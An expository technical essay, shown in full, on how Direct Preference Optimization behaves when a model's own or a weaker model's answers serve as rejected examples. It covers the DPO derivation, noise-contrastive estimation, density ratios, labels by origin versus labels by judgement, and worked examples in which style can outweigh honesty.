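# What a Language Model Learns When Its Own Outputs Are the Rejected Examples

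## Preference pairs and where the rejected answer comes from

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chatbot. Developers take a language model that can already answer questions, give it two answers to the same prompt, and adjust it so that the answer marked as better (the chosen response) becomes more probable relative to the other (the rejected response). In early work, people read both answers and picked one. In many current pipelines, the model being trained writes the rejected response itself, and in some of these its answer is marked as rejected because the model wrote it, without anyone comparing the two. Such training often improves a model's scores, but it is much less clear what the model learns from it.

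### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word ("learn" and "-ing", say). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

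$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The letter π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. Here the policy is the language model. The model answers a prompt by sampling from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of any long answer is tiny because it is a product of hundreds of factors. Training methods therefore mostly use ratios, which measure how much more probable an answer has become or how much more probable it is than another answer.

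In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. It gains knowledge and fluency but no particular habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer by imitating an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model. SFT uses only good examples: developers collect prompts with the expert's answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Zeng and colleagues note that this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the expert's answers and the model's.

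### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair adds a bad example to a good one. In one from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

To train on such comparisons one needs an account of how they come about, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

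$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. With a gap of 2, the better answer wins about 88 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if a judge perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total, provided the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Because the formula depends only on the gap between rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

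The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, used this model in two steps. Developers first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both steps. They started from the goal that the older method pursued:

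$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, normally the SFT model. Its probabilities are the model's prior distribution. The number β sets the price of moving away from it. This goal has an exact solution, in which each answer keeps its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

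$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains expresses the judge's choice through the probabilities of two language models, the trained one and the frozen one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the first of these to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Its building block is the implicit reward of an answer, $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

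$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. The difference between the two is the margin. Despite its name, an implicit reward measures how a response's probability has changed from what it was before preference training. It is positive if the response has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable.

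Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token chosen response 5 percent more probable. The whole response becomes about 17,000 times more probable, but with β = 0.1, a common setting, its implicit reward is only about 1. If each token of an equally long rejected response becomes 5 percent less probable, its implicit reward is about −1, and the margin is about 2.

The gradient shows what a training step does:

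$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and a weight in the gradient sets the strength of the push. At the start, the model and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the weight is one half. When the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the weight is about 0.12. When the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, the weight rises toward one. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

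The label affects the loss only by determining which answer is $y_w$. The derivation assumed a judge who compares two answers with some error, but the loss can be computed just as well when a script assigns the labels without a judge.

### Four ways to build a pair

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the work on preference data by data quality, type of feedback and how fine-grained the feedback is. It doesn't treat the source of the rejected answer as a separate axis, though recipes differ a great deal on it.

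In the original recipe, described by Rafailov and colleagues, a person picks the better of two answers drawn from the reference policy. Both answers come from the same model, so their source doesn't indicate which one was preferred. Their own experiments instead reused public data. For summaries of Reddit posts, people had compared samples from a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had released, each ending in two answers from an unidentified large model. No SFT model was available for the dialogue data, so they made a reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses.

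An automatic judge can replace the person. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese models, describes sampling four responses per prompt from the model itself. A larger open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, with a filter on the ratio of their lengths. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, did much the same for a small model at the Chinese video company Bilibili. An in-house reward model scored sampled answers to writing prompts, while people built and annotated the pairs that teach constraints such as a length limit. If a question has a definite answer, developers can check responses against an answer key. In a baseline of this type in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the model answers each factual question 16 times. Its most frequent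 wrong answer becomes the rejected response, and the correct answer from the dataset becomes the chosen one.

A third recipe uses someone else's answer as the preferred example and the model's own as the rejected one. In Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), the preferred answers are human demonstrations. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) describes the training as distinguishing these demonstrations from the outputs of the model's previous version. The same recipe is used in distillation, which trains a small "student" model on a large "teacher" model's answers. According to Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, preference-based distillation commonly treats the teacher's response as preferred and the student's as rejected.

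*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs in the simplest way. For each prompt, it uses one answer from the student before any fine-tuning as the rejected answer and one from the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, as the preferred answer, with no filter or judge. The student goes through a short round of SFT on the teacher's answers before DPO, so the reference policy is a slightly later version of the model that wrote the rejected answers. These answers can fairly be called self-generated rejections, meaning samples from the model under training or from its latest earlier version.

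Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) apply the same layout to personality in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a "constitution" for each of 11 personas, which range from humorous and loving to deliberately malicious. Each constitution lists about ten first-person statements of character. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads a constitution and answers prompts in character, and its answers become the chosen responses. The student answers the same prompts without these instructions, and its answers become the rejected responses.

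In the last recipe, neither answer comes from the model being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with DPO on pairs from two weaker models. When the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Tülu 3 scored 0.4 points higher on average than when it was trained on its original preference data, which strong models had supervised. Chosen responses from a small Llama model raised Tülu 3's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.5 points even though the Llama model was worse at such problems than Tülu 3, so copying better answers can hardly explain the gain.

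*Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, adopts the idea for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The chosen responses come from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on 200,000 prompts. Further SFT on the larger model's responses had made Olmo worse, but pairing those responses with bad ones gave a useful training signal. The method was chosen partly out of necessity, because having a language model judge pairs works best when the answers come from a varied pool of models, and there were few open models that showed their reasoning.

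### Labels by origin and labels by judgement

These recipes differ in how they choose the preferred answer, which matters more here than how many models they involve. A pair is labelled by judgement if a person, reward model, test or rule evaluated both answers and selected one. It is labelled by origin if one answer is preferred because of its source, with no comparison of content.

The professor's email can illustrate both kinds of label. A reader who sees the polite apology and the rude excuse and prefers the apology is giving a label by judgement. If the model writes a polite apology, a stronger model writes another, and a script marks the stronger model's version as chosen, the pair has a label by origin. The script rejects the first apology only because of which model wrote it, even though nothing is wrong with the text.

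| Recipe | Chosen response | Rejected response | Same author? | Label by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, general outline | Sample from the reference policy | Another such sample | Yes | Judgement (people) |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Model's own best-scoring sample | Its own worst-scoring sample | Yes | Judgement (language model) |
| *Beyond Reasoning*, DPO baseline | Correct answer from the dataset | Model's most frequent wrong answer | No | Judgement (answer key) |
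| Cai and colleagues | Teacher's answer that passed checks | Answer that failed them, from the student or another model | No | Judgement (tests) |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat's answer | Student's answer | No | Origin |
| Maiya and colleagues | Teacher's answer in character | Student's plain answer | No | Origin |
| *Olmo 3* | Answer from Qwen3 32B | Answer from Qwen3 0.6B | No | Origin |

Checking answers for correctness does not remove the stylistic differences between their authors. In the coding experiments of Cai and colleagues, every rejected program fails at least one test, so the labels are right, but every chosen program comes from the teacher. A model could therefore lower the loss on those pairs equally by favoring correct programs or by favoring the teacher's style.

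Judgements about which answer is better are also unreliable. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from two well-trained models, two people agreed on the winner only 65 percent of the time, and GPT-4 with a simple prompt favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Labels by origin, which always prefer the answer from a favoured source, are perfectly consistent, but they are right about quality only when that source gives the better answer to the prompt.

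Li and colleagues tried two schemes for building safety pairs, both meant to teach the same lesson, and got different results when a person wrote the chosen response than when the model did. In the first scheme, the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, and the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer. In the second, a system prompt told the SFT model to refuse, and its own refusal became the chosen response. They adopted the second because the human refusals were improbable under the SFT model, and training toward them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things. Li and colleagues give no refusal rates for the two schemes, and the refusals differed in more than their author. Their example of a human refusal is a stock apology, while the model's own explains the harm and suggests an alternative.

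### When the model is already aligned

An "aligned model" here is one that already follows instructions and often refuses harmful requests. The term does not imply that the model has good values. The student models in the work of Chen and of Maiya are aligned in this sense, since both teams started from publicly released instruction-tuned models. When answers are labeled as rejected because such a model wrote them, many of them may be perfectly acceptable.

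Chen and colleagues justify their labels by the gap in ability, calling a small student's answers "almost strictly inferior" to the teacher's. They expect this assumption to weaken as students grow, and name 72 billion parameters as a size where it may. Their own figures suggest that it weakens at much smaller sizes. On a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o, as scored by GPT-4o itself, the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen student gets 48.7 on ordinary chat prompts, or roughly 95 percent of GPT-4o's marks, and the teacher gets 51.7, or about 107 percent. Averages don't show how many pairs are mislabeled, but with a gap this narrow it would be surprising if the teacher's answer were better in every pair.

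In an example from Maiya and colleagues, a user asks where to buy steroids and Llama 3.1 8B answers, "I can't help with that." Their retrained versions also refuse, one sarcastically, one gently, and one in verse-like prose about rivers and stone. If a harmful request like this is in the training data, the chosen and rejected responses are both refusals, so the pair can't teach the model that refusing is better than complying.

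An aligned model may learn any of three things when its own, often acceptable, answers are the rejected ones. It may acquire a value, meaning a disposition to prefer answers because of a property such as honesty or harmlessness, even when style, author and topic change. It may instead learn to imitate the source of the chosen responses, whatever that source is like. Or it may only learn to move away from its prior distribution, making its old answers less probable without learning which answers should replace them.

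## What a contrastive loss can recover

Mathematics can narrow these possibilities before anyone runs an experiment. The DPO loss is the loss of a classifier trained to tell the chosen response from the rejected one. With enough data, such a classifier learns a density ratio, which is the probability of a response under the source of the chosen responses divided by its probability under the source of the rejected ones. This ratio reflects every difference between the two sources, whether in honesty or punctuation.

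### Learning a distribution by telling it from noise

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) deals with models that give every possible observation a score but not a probability. Turning the scores into probabilities means dividing by their sum over all possible observations, which nobody can compute for images or long texts. (The $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO is a sum of the same kind.) Noise-contrastive estimation, or NCE, avoids computing the sum by training a classifier to tell the real data from artificial samples, which are drawn from a noise distribution with a known formula.

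The classifier has no parameters of its own. With equal numbers of real and artificial samples, it computes the probability that a sample $u$ is real as

$$P(\text{real} \mid u) = \frac{p_{\text{model}}(u)}{p_{\text{model}}(u) + p_{\text{noise}}(u)}$$

This is what Bayes' rule gives if we assume that the real data follow $p_{\text{model}}$. Because the noise distribution is fixed, training can improve the classifier only by changing $p_{\text{model}}$.

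Suppose an observation makes up 3 percent of the real data and 1 percent of the noise. Three out of four times it appears, it comes from the real data. The loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies, so the best output here is 0.75. The formula gives 0.75 only if $p_{\text{model}}(u)$ is 0.03, the true value. The same argument applies to every observation, so the best classifier outputs $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{noise}})$, and the model can produce that only by matching the data distribution.

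Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the proofs in a longer article, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012). There is no other optimum, provided the noise distribution gives some probability to everything that occurs in the data. For example, a model can't learn anything about a distribution over positive numbers by contrasting its samples with noise that is always negative. At the optimum, the model's probabilities sum to one without being constrained to. NCE becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood, the method behind SFT, when noise samples far outnumber real ones and the model's probabilities already sum to one, as a language model's do.

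These guarantees assume unlimited data. With limited data, how much the model learns depends heavily on the noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen warn that if the noise is very different from the data, the classification may be too easy to require learning much about the data's structure. For example, a classifier can do very well at telling English sentences from random strings of letters by checking for common short words, without learning grammar. Goodfellow (2014) remarks in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* that models trained against noise that is too simple "often underfit badly".

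In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, NCE learned almost nothing beyond its noise. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, measured how well models fit the images in bits per dimension, where lower is better. They first used as noise a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) fitted to the images. The Gaussian alone scored 2.01, and the model that NCE trained against it scored between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on the method of measurement. There was much more to learn, since a method that splits the same task into smaller steps scored between 1.35 and 1.39 from the same starting point. When the noise came from a neural network that already imitated the digits well and scored 1.12, plain NCE reached about 1.10, but nearly all of that quality came from the noise.

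The usual advice is therefore to pick noise that resembles the data. In 2010, Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model to the data and using its samples as the noise, which is close to what developers do when they reject a language model's own answers. Goodfellow extended this with a scheme in which the current model supplies the noise at every step. However, *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows that the data distribution itself is not the best noise. In two of the limiting cases the paper solves, the best noise puts extra weight on regions where the model's sensitivity to its parameters changes quickly.

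### What the DPO loss estimates

DPO's classification task differs slightly from NCE's. The classifier gets two answers at once, one from each source, and has to identify the chosen one. This is also density-ratio estimation by logistic regression, as *BSO* (2026) notes, crediting the observation to Kim and colleagues (2025).

The optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Fix a prompt. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and $\pi_l$ the one that the rejected responses come from. Someone draws one answer from each and hands over the two, $a$ and $b$, without saying which is which. Either $a$ came from the chosen source and $b$ from the rejected one, which happens with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, or it was the other way round, with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The probability that $a$ is the chosen response is therefore

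$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b) + \pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right)$$

DPO estimates this same probability as $\sigma(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b))$. The loss is lowest when the estimate is right for every pair, and that requires the implicit reward of each answer to equal the logarithm of its density ratio, plus some constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Since the implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, solving for the policy gives

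$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived this result differently in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the policy to zero. The result means that training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that is large if the answer is typical of the chosen source and small if it is typical of the rejected source.

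The derivation multiplies $\pi_w(a)$ by $\pi_l(b)$, which is valid only if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently. Pairs labelled by origin usually meet this condition. In *SODA*, for instance, GPT-5-Chat answers the prompt without the student's answer as input. Independence fails when a judge compares two answers and picks one, because whether an answer is chosen then depends on the other answer.

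The right side of the first formula has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with the log density ratio as the reward, although the derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model or any judge. So a dataset of pairs labelled by origin looks just like one labelled by a judge who considers only how much more typical an answer is of the chosen source than of the rejected one. Pan and colleagues therefore describe DPO as implicitly learning this reward.

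If there is a real judge whose choices fit Bradley-Terry, the optimum is the older one, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. It can be the same whichever answers the judge was shown. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this invariance fragile. They studied Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO, without assuming Bradley-Terry. They found cases where the answers had a clear order from best to worst, yet the choice of sampling distribution could put the best answer in any position except last. So the source of the answers can matter with a judge too, though less directly than when the source itself serves as the label.

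Pan and colleagues also argue from their formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, so it would be unreasonable to expect a trained model to write much better answers than the ones it was trained toward. This may be a sound rule of thumb, but the formula sets no such limit. If a model is honest in 50 percent of its answers, it can still improve by training on pairs from two less honest models, where the chosen source is honest 40 percent of the time and the rejected source 20 percent. The formula then favours an honest answer over a dishonest one by a factor of about 2.7, and at β = 1 the trained model is honest about 73 percent of the time. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reported gains of this kind from pairs written by weaker models. The formula reduces to imitation of the chosen source only when the model generates the rejected responses itself.

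Another limit, similar to NCE's condition on the noise, is that the loss gives no signal about an answer that neither source ever writes. Pan and colleagues prove that the probability of such an answer stays the same, however good the answer is. Their proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. A neural network shares its parameters across all answers, so in practice the probabilities of unseen answers do change. The formula doesn't predict how they change, because that depends on how the network generalises.

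### Imitation at β = 1, exaggeration below it

When the rejected answers come from the reference policy, $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At β = 1 the two then cancel:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi_w$$

The trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen source. This is the NCE result again, with the reference policy as the noise. Ideal SFT on the chosen responses alone would produce the same distribution.

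At other values of β the model stops short of the chosen source or goes past it. This is easiest to see in log-odds. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of answers, its log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50 percent and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100 percent. For a feature that is independent of everything else in the answer, the optimum is

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\big(\text{log-odds of chosen source} - \text{log-odds before}\big)$$

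At β = 2 the model moves half the distance to the chosen source, and at β = 0.5 it moves twice the distance. According to Pan and colleagues, developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which moves the model ten to thirty-three times the distance. Even a small difference between the sources becomes large at these settings. If the model uses a semicolon in 10 percent of its answers and the chosen source uses one in 12 percent, the optimal model at β = 0.1 uses one in 46 percent.

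Pan and colleagues give a second description of the optimum that makes the overshoot easier to interpret. The same policy minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_l) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With rejected answers from the reference policy, the last two terms combine and leave

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w) - (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

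The first term draws the model toward the chosen source. The second lowers the objective as the model moves away from the reference policy, and it disappears only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it has nine-tenths of the weight of the first. At ordinary settings, the ideal solution therefore both imitates the chosen source and moves away from the reference policy. Moving away is penalized only weakly when β is low, and when the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the data also constantly push the model away from it.

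Developers usually stop after a few passes over the data with a small learning rate, so real training runs don't reach this optimum and the 46 percent is not a forecast. The optimum may not even exist. In a dataset of long answers, almost every answer occurs once, as either chosen or rejected, so its estimated density ratio is infinite or zero and the loss can keep falling as the margins grow. IPO was designed to avoid this kind of overfitting, and its loss sets a fixed target for the margin instead of always favouring a larger one. For DPO, the formula is best read as giving the direction of training and the relative strength of its push along each feature.

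The formula also describes only probability ratios. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that an answer with a higher implicit reward than its rival isn't necessarily more probable, and that both answers can lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the chosen one. In the ideal solution, answers typical of the chosen source do gain probability, but a partly trained network can lower the loss without making them more probable.

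### Honesty and style under two kinds of label

To see how the density ratio treats a value such as honesty, suppose a model gives honest answers half the time and flattering ones the other half. It writes 10 percent of its answers in a recognisable style, A. The source of the chosen answers is honest 80 percent of the time and uses style A 90 percent of the time. Honesty and style are independent for both the model and the source.

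The chosen source's odds of honesty are 4 to 1 and the model's are 1 to 1, so an honest answer has 4 times the density ratio of a flattering one in the same style. When pairs are labelled by origin, its reward is therefore higher by log 4, or 1.39. For style A, the source's odds are 9 to 1 and the model's are 1 to 9, so the factor is 81 and the difference in reward is log 81, or 4.39. Style affects the reward more than three times as much as honesty because the two sources differ more in style.

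The model learns something about honesty from these pairs. Between two answers in the same style, the honest one has the higher reward. But when honesty and style favor different answers, style determines which has the higher reward. Flattering answers in style A make up 18 percent of what the source of the chosen answers writes and 5 percent of what the model writes, a density ratio of 3.6. Honest answers in the model's usual style make up 8 percent of the source's answers and 45 percent of the model's, a ratio of about 0.18. Given one of each, the ideal classifier would assign a 95 percent probability to the flattering answer being the chosen one.

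When a judge labels the answers instead, the model writes both of them, one honest and one flattering. The judge ignores style and picks the honest answer 80 percent of the time. The odds that the honest answer wins are 4 to 1, so honesty again gets log 4. Style gets zero because style A is as common among the winners as among the losers.

| | Honest answers | Answers in style A |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 50% | 10% |
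| Chosen source | 80% | 90% |
| After training on labels by origin, β = 1 | 80% | 90% |
| After training on labels by origin, β = 0.5 | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| After training on labels by judgement, β = 1 | 80% | 10% |
| After training on labels by judgement, β = 0.5 | 94.1% | 10% |

An evaluation that measured only honesty would show no difference between the two kinds of label. With both, at β = 0.5, honesty rises past the 80 percent that the labels support, which many developers would welcome. The two kinds of label differ in what else training exaggerates along with honesty.

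In the pairs labelled by origin, the chosen answer is honest and the rejected one flattering 40 percent of the time, and the reverse is true 10 percent of the time. The honest answer therefore wins in 80 percent of the pairs that differ in honesty, the same share as with the judge, which is why the two honesty figures match. Labelling by origin works like using a judge who is wrong about honesty 20 percent of the time but almost never wrong about style.

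The judge's pairs also show why the independence assumption matters. In these pairs, 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected answers are honest. Putting these shares into the formula of Pan and colleagues would give honesty a factor of 16. The correct factor is 4, because each pair contains exactly one honest answer, so the two answers are not independent.

The reward for style is zero only if the judge ignores style, and real judges often don't. Rafailov and colleagues noticed, for example, that GPT-4 prefers longer summaries. That preference would appear as a positive reward for length, and a low β would exaggerate it just as it exaggerates honesty. When a judge chooses the labels, the reward reflects whatever the judge responds to. If the labels instead record which author wrote each text, the reward reflects whatever distinguishes the two authors, which usually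 includes many more features than a judge responds to.

Ranking answers by probability ratio can also give a different order here from ranking them by raw probability. After training on the judge's labels at β = 1, honest answers in style A have a higher implicit reward than flattering answers in the usual style, but they make up only 8 percent of the model's output, compared with 18 percent for the flattering ones. This is because the model seldom wrote in style A before training, and the labels did not favor that style.

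### When two authors are too easy to tell apart

So far the argument has assumed that the classifier finds the true density ratio. When the two distributions are far apart, it often doesn't, even though it classifies almost perfectly. Rhodes and colleagues named this the density-chasm problem. In their tests, estimates became unreliable when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats. A divergence of 20 nats means that the natural logarithm of the density ratio averages 20, so a typical sample is hundreds of millions of times more probable under its own distribution than under the other.

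The loss is nearly flat when the log ratio is large, so it barely penalizes large errors there. If a sample from the first distribution has a true log ratio of 20, a classifier that estimates it correctly has a loss of about two billionths on that sample. A classifier that estimates 10 is wrong about the density ratio by a factor of 22,000, but its loss is still only about 0.00005. Only samples from the region where the distributions overlap could expose the error clearly, and a dataset of ordinary size contains hardly any.

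Rhodes and colleagues showed this with a problem that should be easy. They estimated the density ratio between a very narrow Gaussian and a broad one, using a classifier with the correct form and one adjustable parameter. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far off. In the range they tested, the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to shrink linearly. To fix this, they build a chain of intermediate distributions between the two, estimate the ratio between neighbours, and multiply the results. With 100 samples, this telescoping method was more accurate than the direct estimate with 100,000.

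*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, including Rhodes and Gutmann, 2023) confirmed the problem but found a fault in the telescoping remedy. A classifier easily separated two narrow bell curves centred at −1 and 1 but got their density ratio completely wrong. The telescoping method also did badly, because each classifier in its chain learns from samples of two neighbouring distributions but must then give estimates for samples from the far ends. The paper replaces the chain with a single classifier that sorts samples from all the distributions at once.

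Language models seem to have similar problems. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) lists NCE among the methods that can become unstable when two distributions barely overlap. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier method that aligned language models by estimating a density ratio directly. In theory, that method converges on the preferred distribution as data accumulate, but in practice spikes in the gradient made it unstable.

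Long answers from different authors can easily be 20 nats apart, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose each token is on average about 10 percent more probable under its real author than under the other, which is a divergence of 0.1 nats per token. The total is then 20 nats for a 200-token answer and 100 for a 1,000-token one. A strong model's answer and a student's, or a person's and a model's, may well be this far apart even if a reader would find them much alike.

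The first features to suffer are those that are weak compared with the features that reveal authorship, as honesty is in the example. Learning only about style would lower the classifier's average loss from 0.69 to 0.18, while learning only about honesty would lower it to 0.60. With a single style feature, there is still a fair amount of evidence about honesty, because the two answers have the same style in 18 percent of pairs, leaving honesty as the only clue. But real authors differ in many ways. If the two sources differ in five independent style features, each as lopsided as style A, the style clues balance out in only about 1.5 pairs per thousand. A dataset of 10,000 pairs has around 15 of these, and in half of them the two answers don't differ in honesty either. In nearly all the other pairs, style alone soon produces a large margin, so the weight in the DPO gradient drops toward zero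 and the pair stops contributing. Five such features amount to less than 9 nats, so this happens well before the point at which Rhodes and colleagues saw estimates fail.

Training still pushes the model somewhat toward honesty early on, when every pair has a weight of one half and the chosen answers are honest more often than the rejected ones. How much it learns about honesty before the style features dominate depends on how quickly it learns honesty and those features, which the theory of the optimum doesn't cover. With separable authors, the learned reward for honesty would reach log 4 given unlimited data, but a real training run may well stop before that point.

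The figure of 20 nats comes from experiments with Gaussians and images, so it shouldn't be taken as a threshold for text. DPO also differs from an ordinary ratio estimator in ways that may help. It starts from a language model that already writes well, with every implicit reward at zero, and the model can improve without an accurate ratio as long as it moves in a useful direction. A poor estimate matters more when we want to know what the model has learned, because a model can classify the training pairs accurately with almost any balance between honesty and style.

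Pairs that a single model writes and a judge labels mostly avoid the chasm. In the example, the judge's chosen and rejected answers differ only in how often they are honest, and the divergence between them is about 0.8 nats. This is true whether the answers are 20 or 2,000 tokens long, because the same model wrote both and extra length doesn't make them easier to tell apart.

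## Why rejecting one's own samples amounts to imitation

When a model's own samples serve as the rejected answers and β is 1, the ideal end point of DPO is a copy of the chosen source. Real training runs stop well before that point, but a similar result holds on the first training step and needs fewer assumptions. On that step, the rejected answers cancel out on average, so the model moves as it would under SFT on the chosen answers, and any effect of the rejected answers comes in later steps.

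### When the noise is a copy of the model

Goodfellow proved in 2014 that when the noise in noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) is a fresh copy of the model at every training step, the expected gradient is half the gradient of maximum likelihood. He called this case self-contrastive estimation.

NCE adjusts the parameters θ of a model $p_\theta$ to maximise

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \text{data}}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(u)}{p_\theta(u) + q(u)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{u \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(u)}{p_\theta(u) + q(u)}\right]$$

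where $q$ is the noise distribution. The first term is high when the classifier recognises real data, the second when it recognises noise. Differentiating with respect to θ, with $q$ held fixed, gives

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\frac{q}{p_\theta + q}\,\nabla \log p_\theta\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p_\theta}{p_\theta + q}\,\nabla \log p_\theta\right]$$

At the moment of copying, $q$ equals $p_\theta$, so both fractions are one half:

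$$\nabla V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta\big]$$

The vector $\nabla \log p_\theta(u)$ is the score of a sample, the direction in which to move the parameters to make that sample more probable. The second term is the average score of the model's own samples, and it is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta\big] = \sum_u p_\theta(u)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(u)}{p_\theta(u)} = \nabla \sum_u p_\theta(u) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

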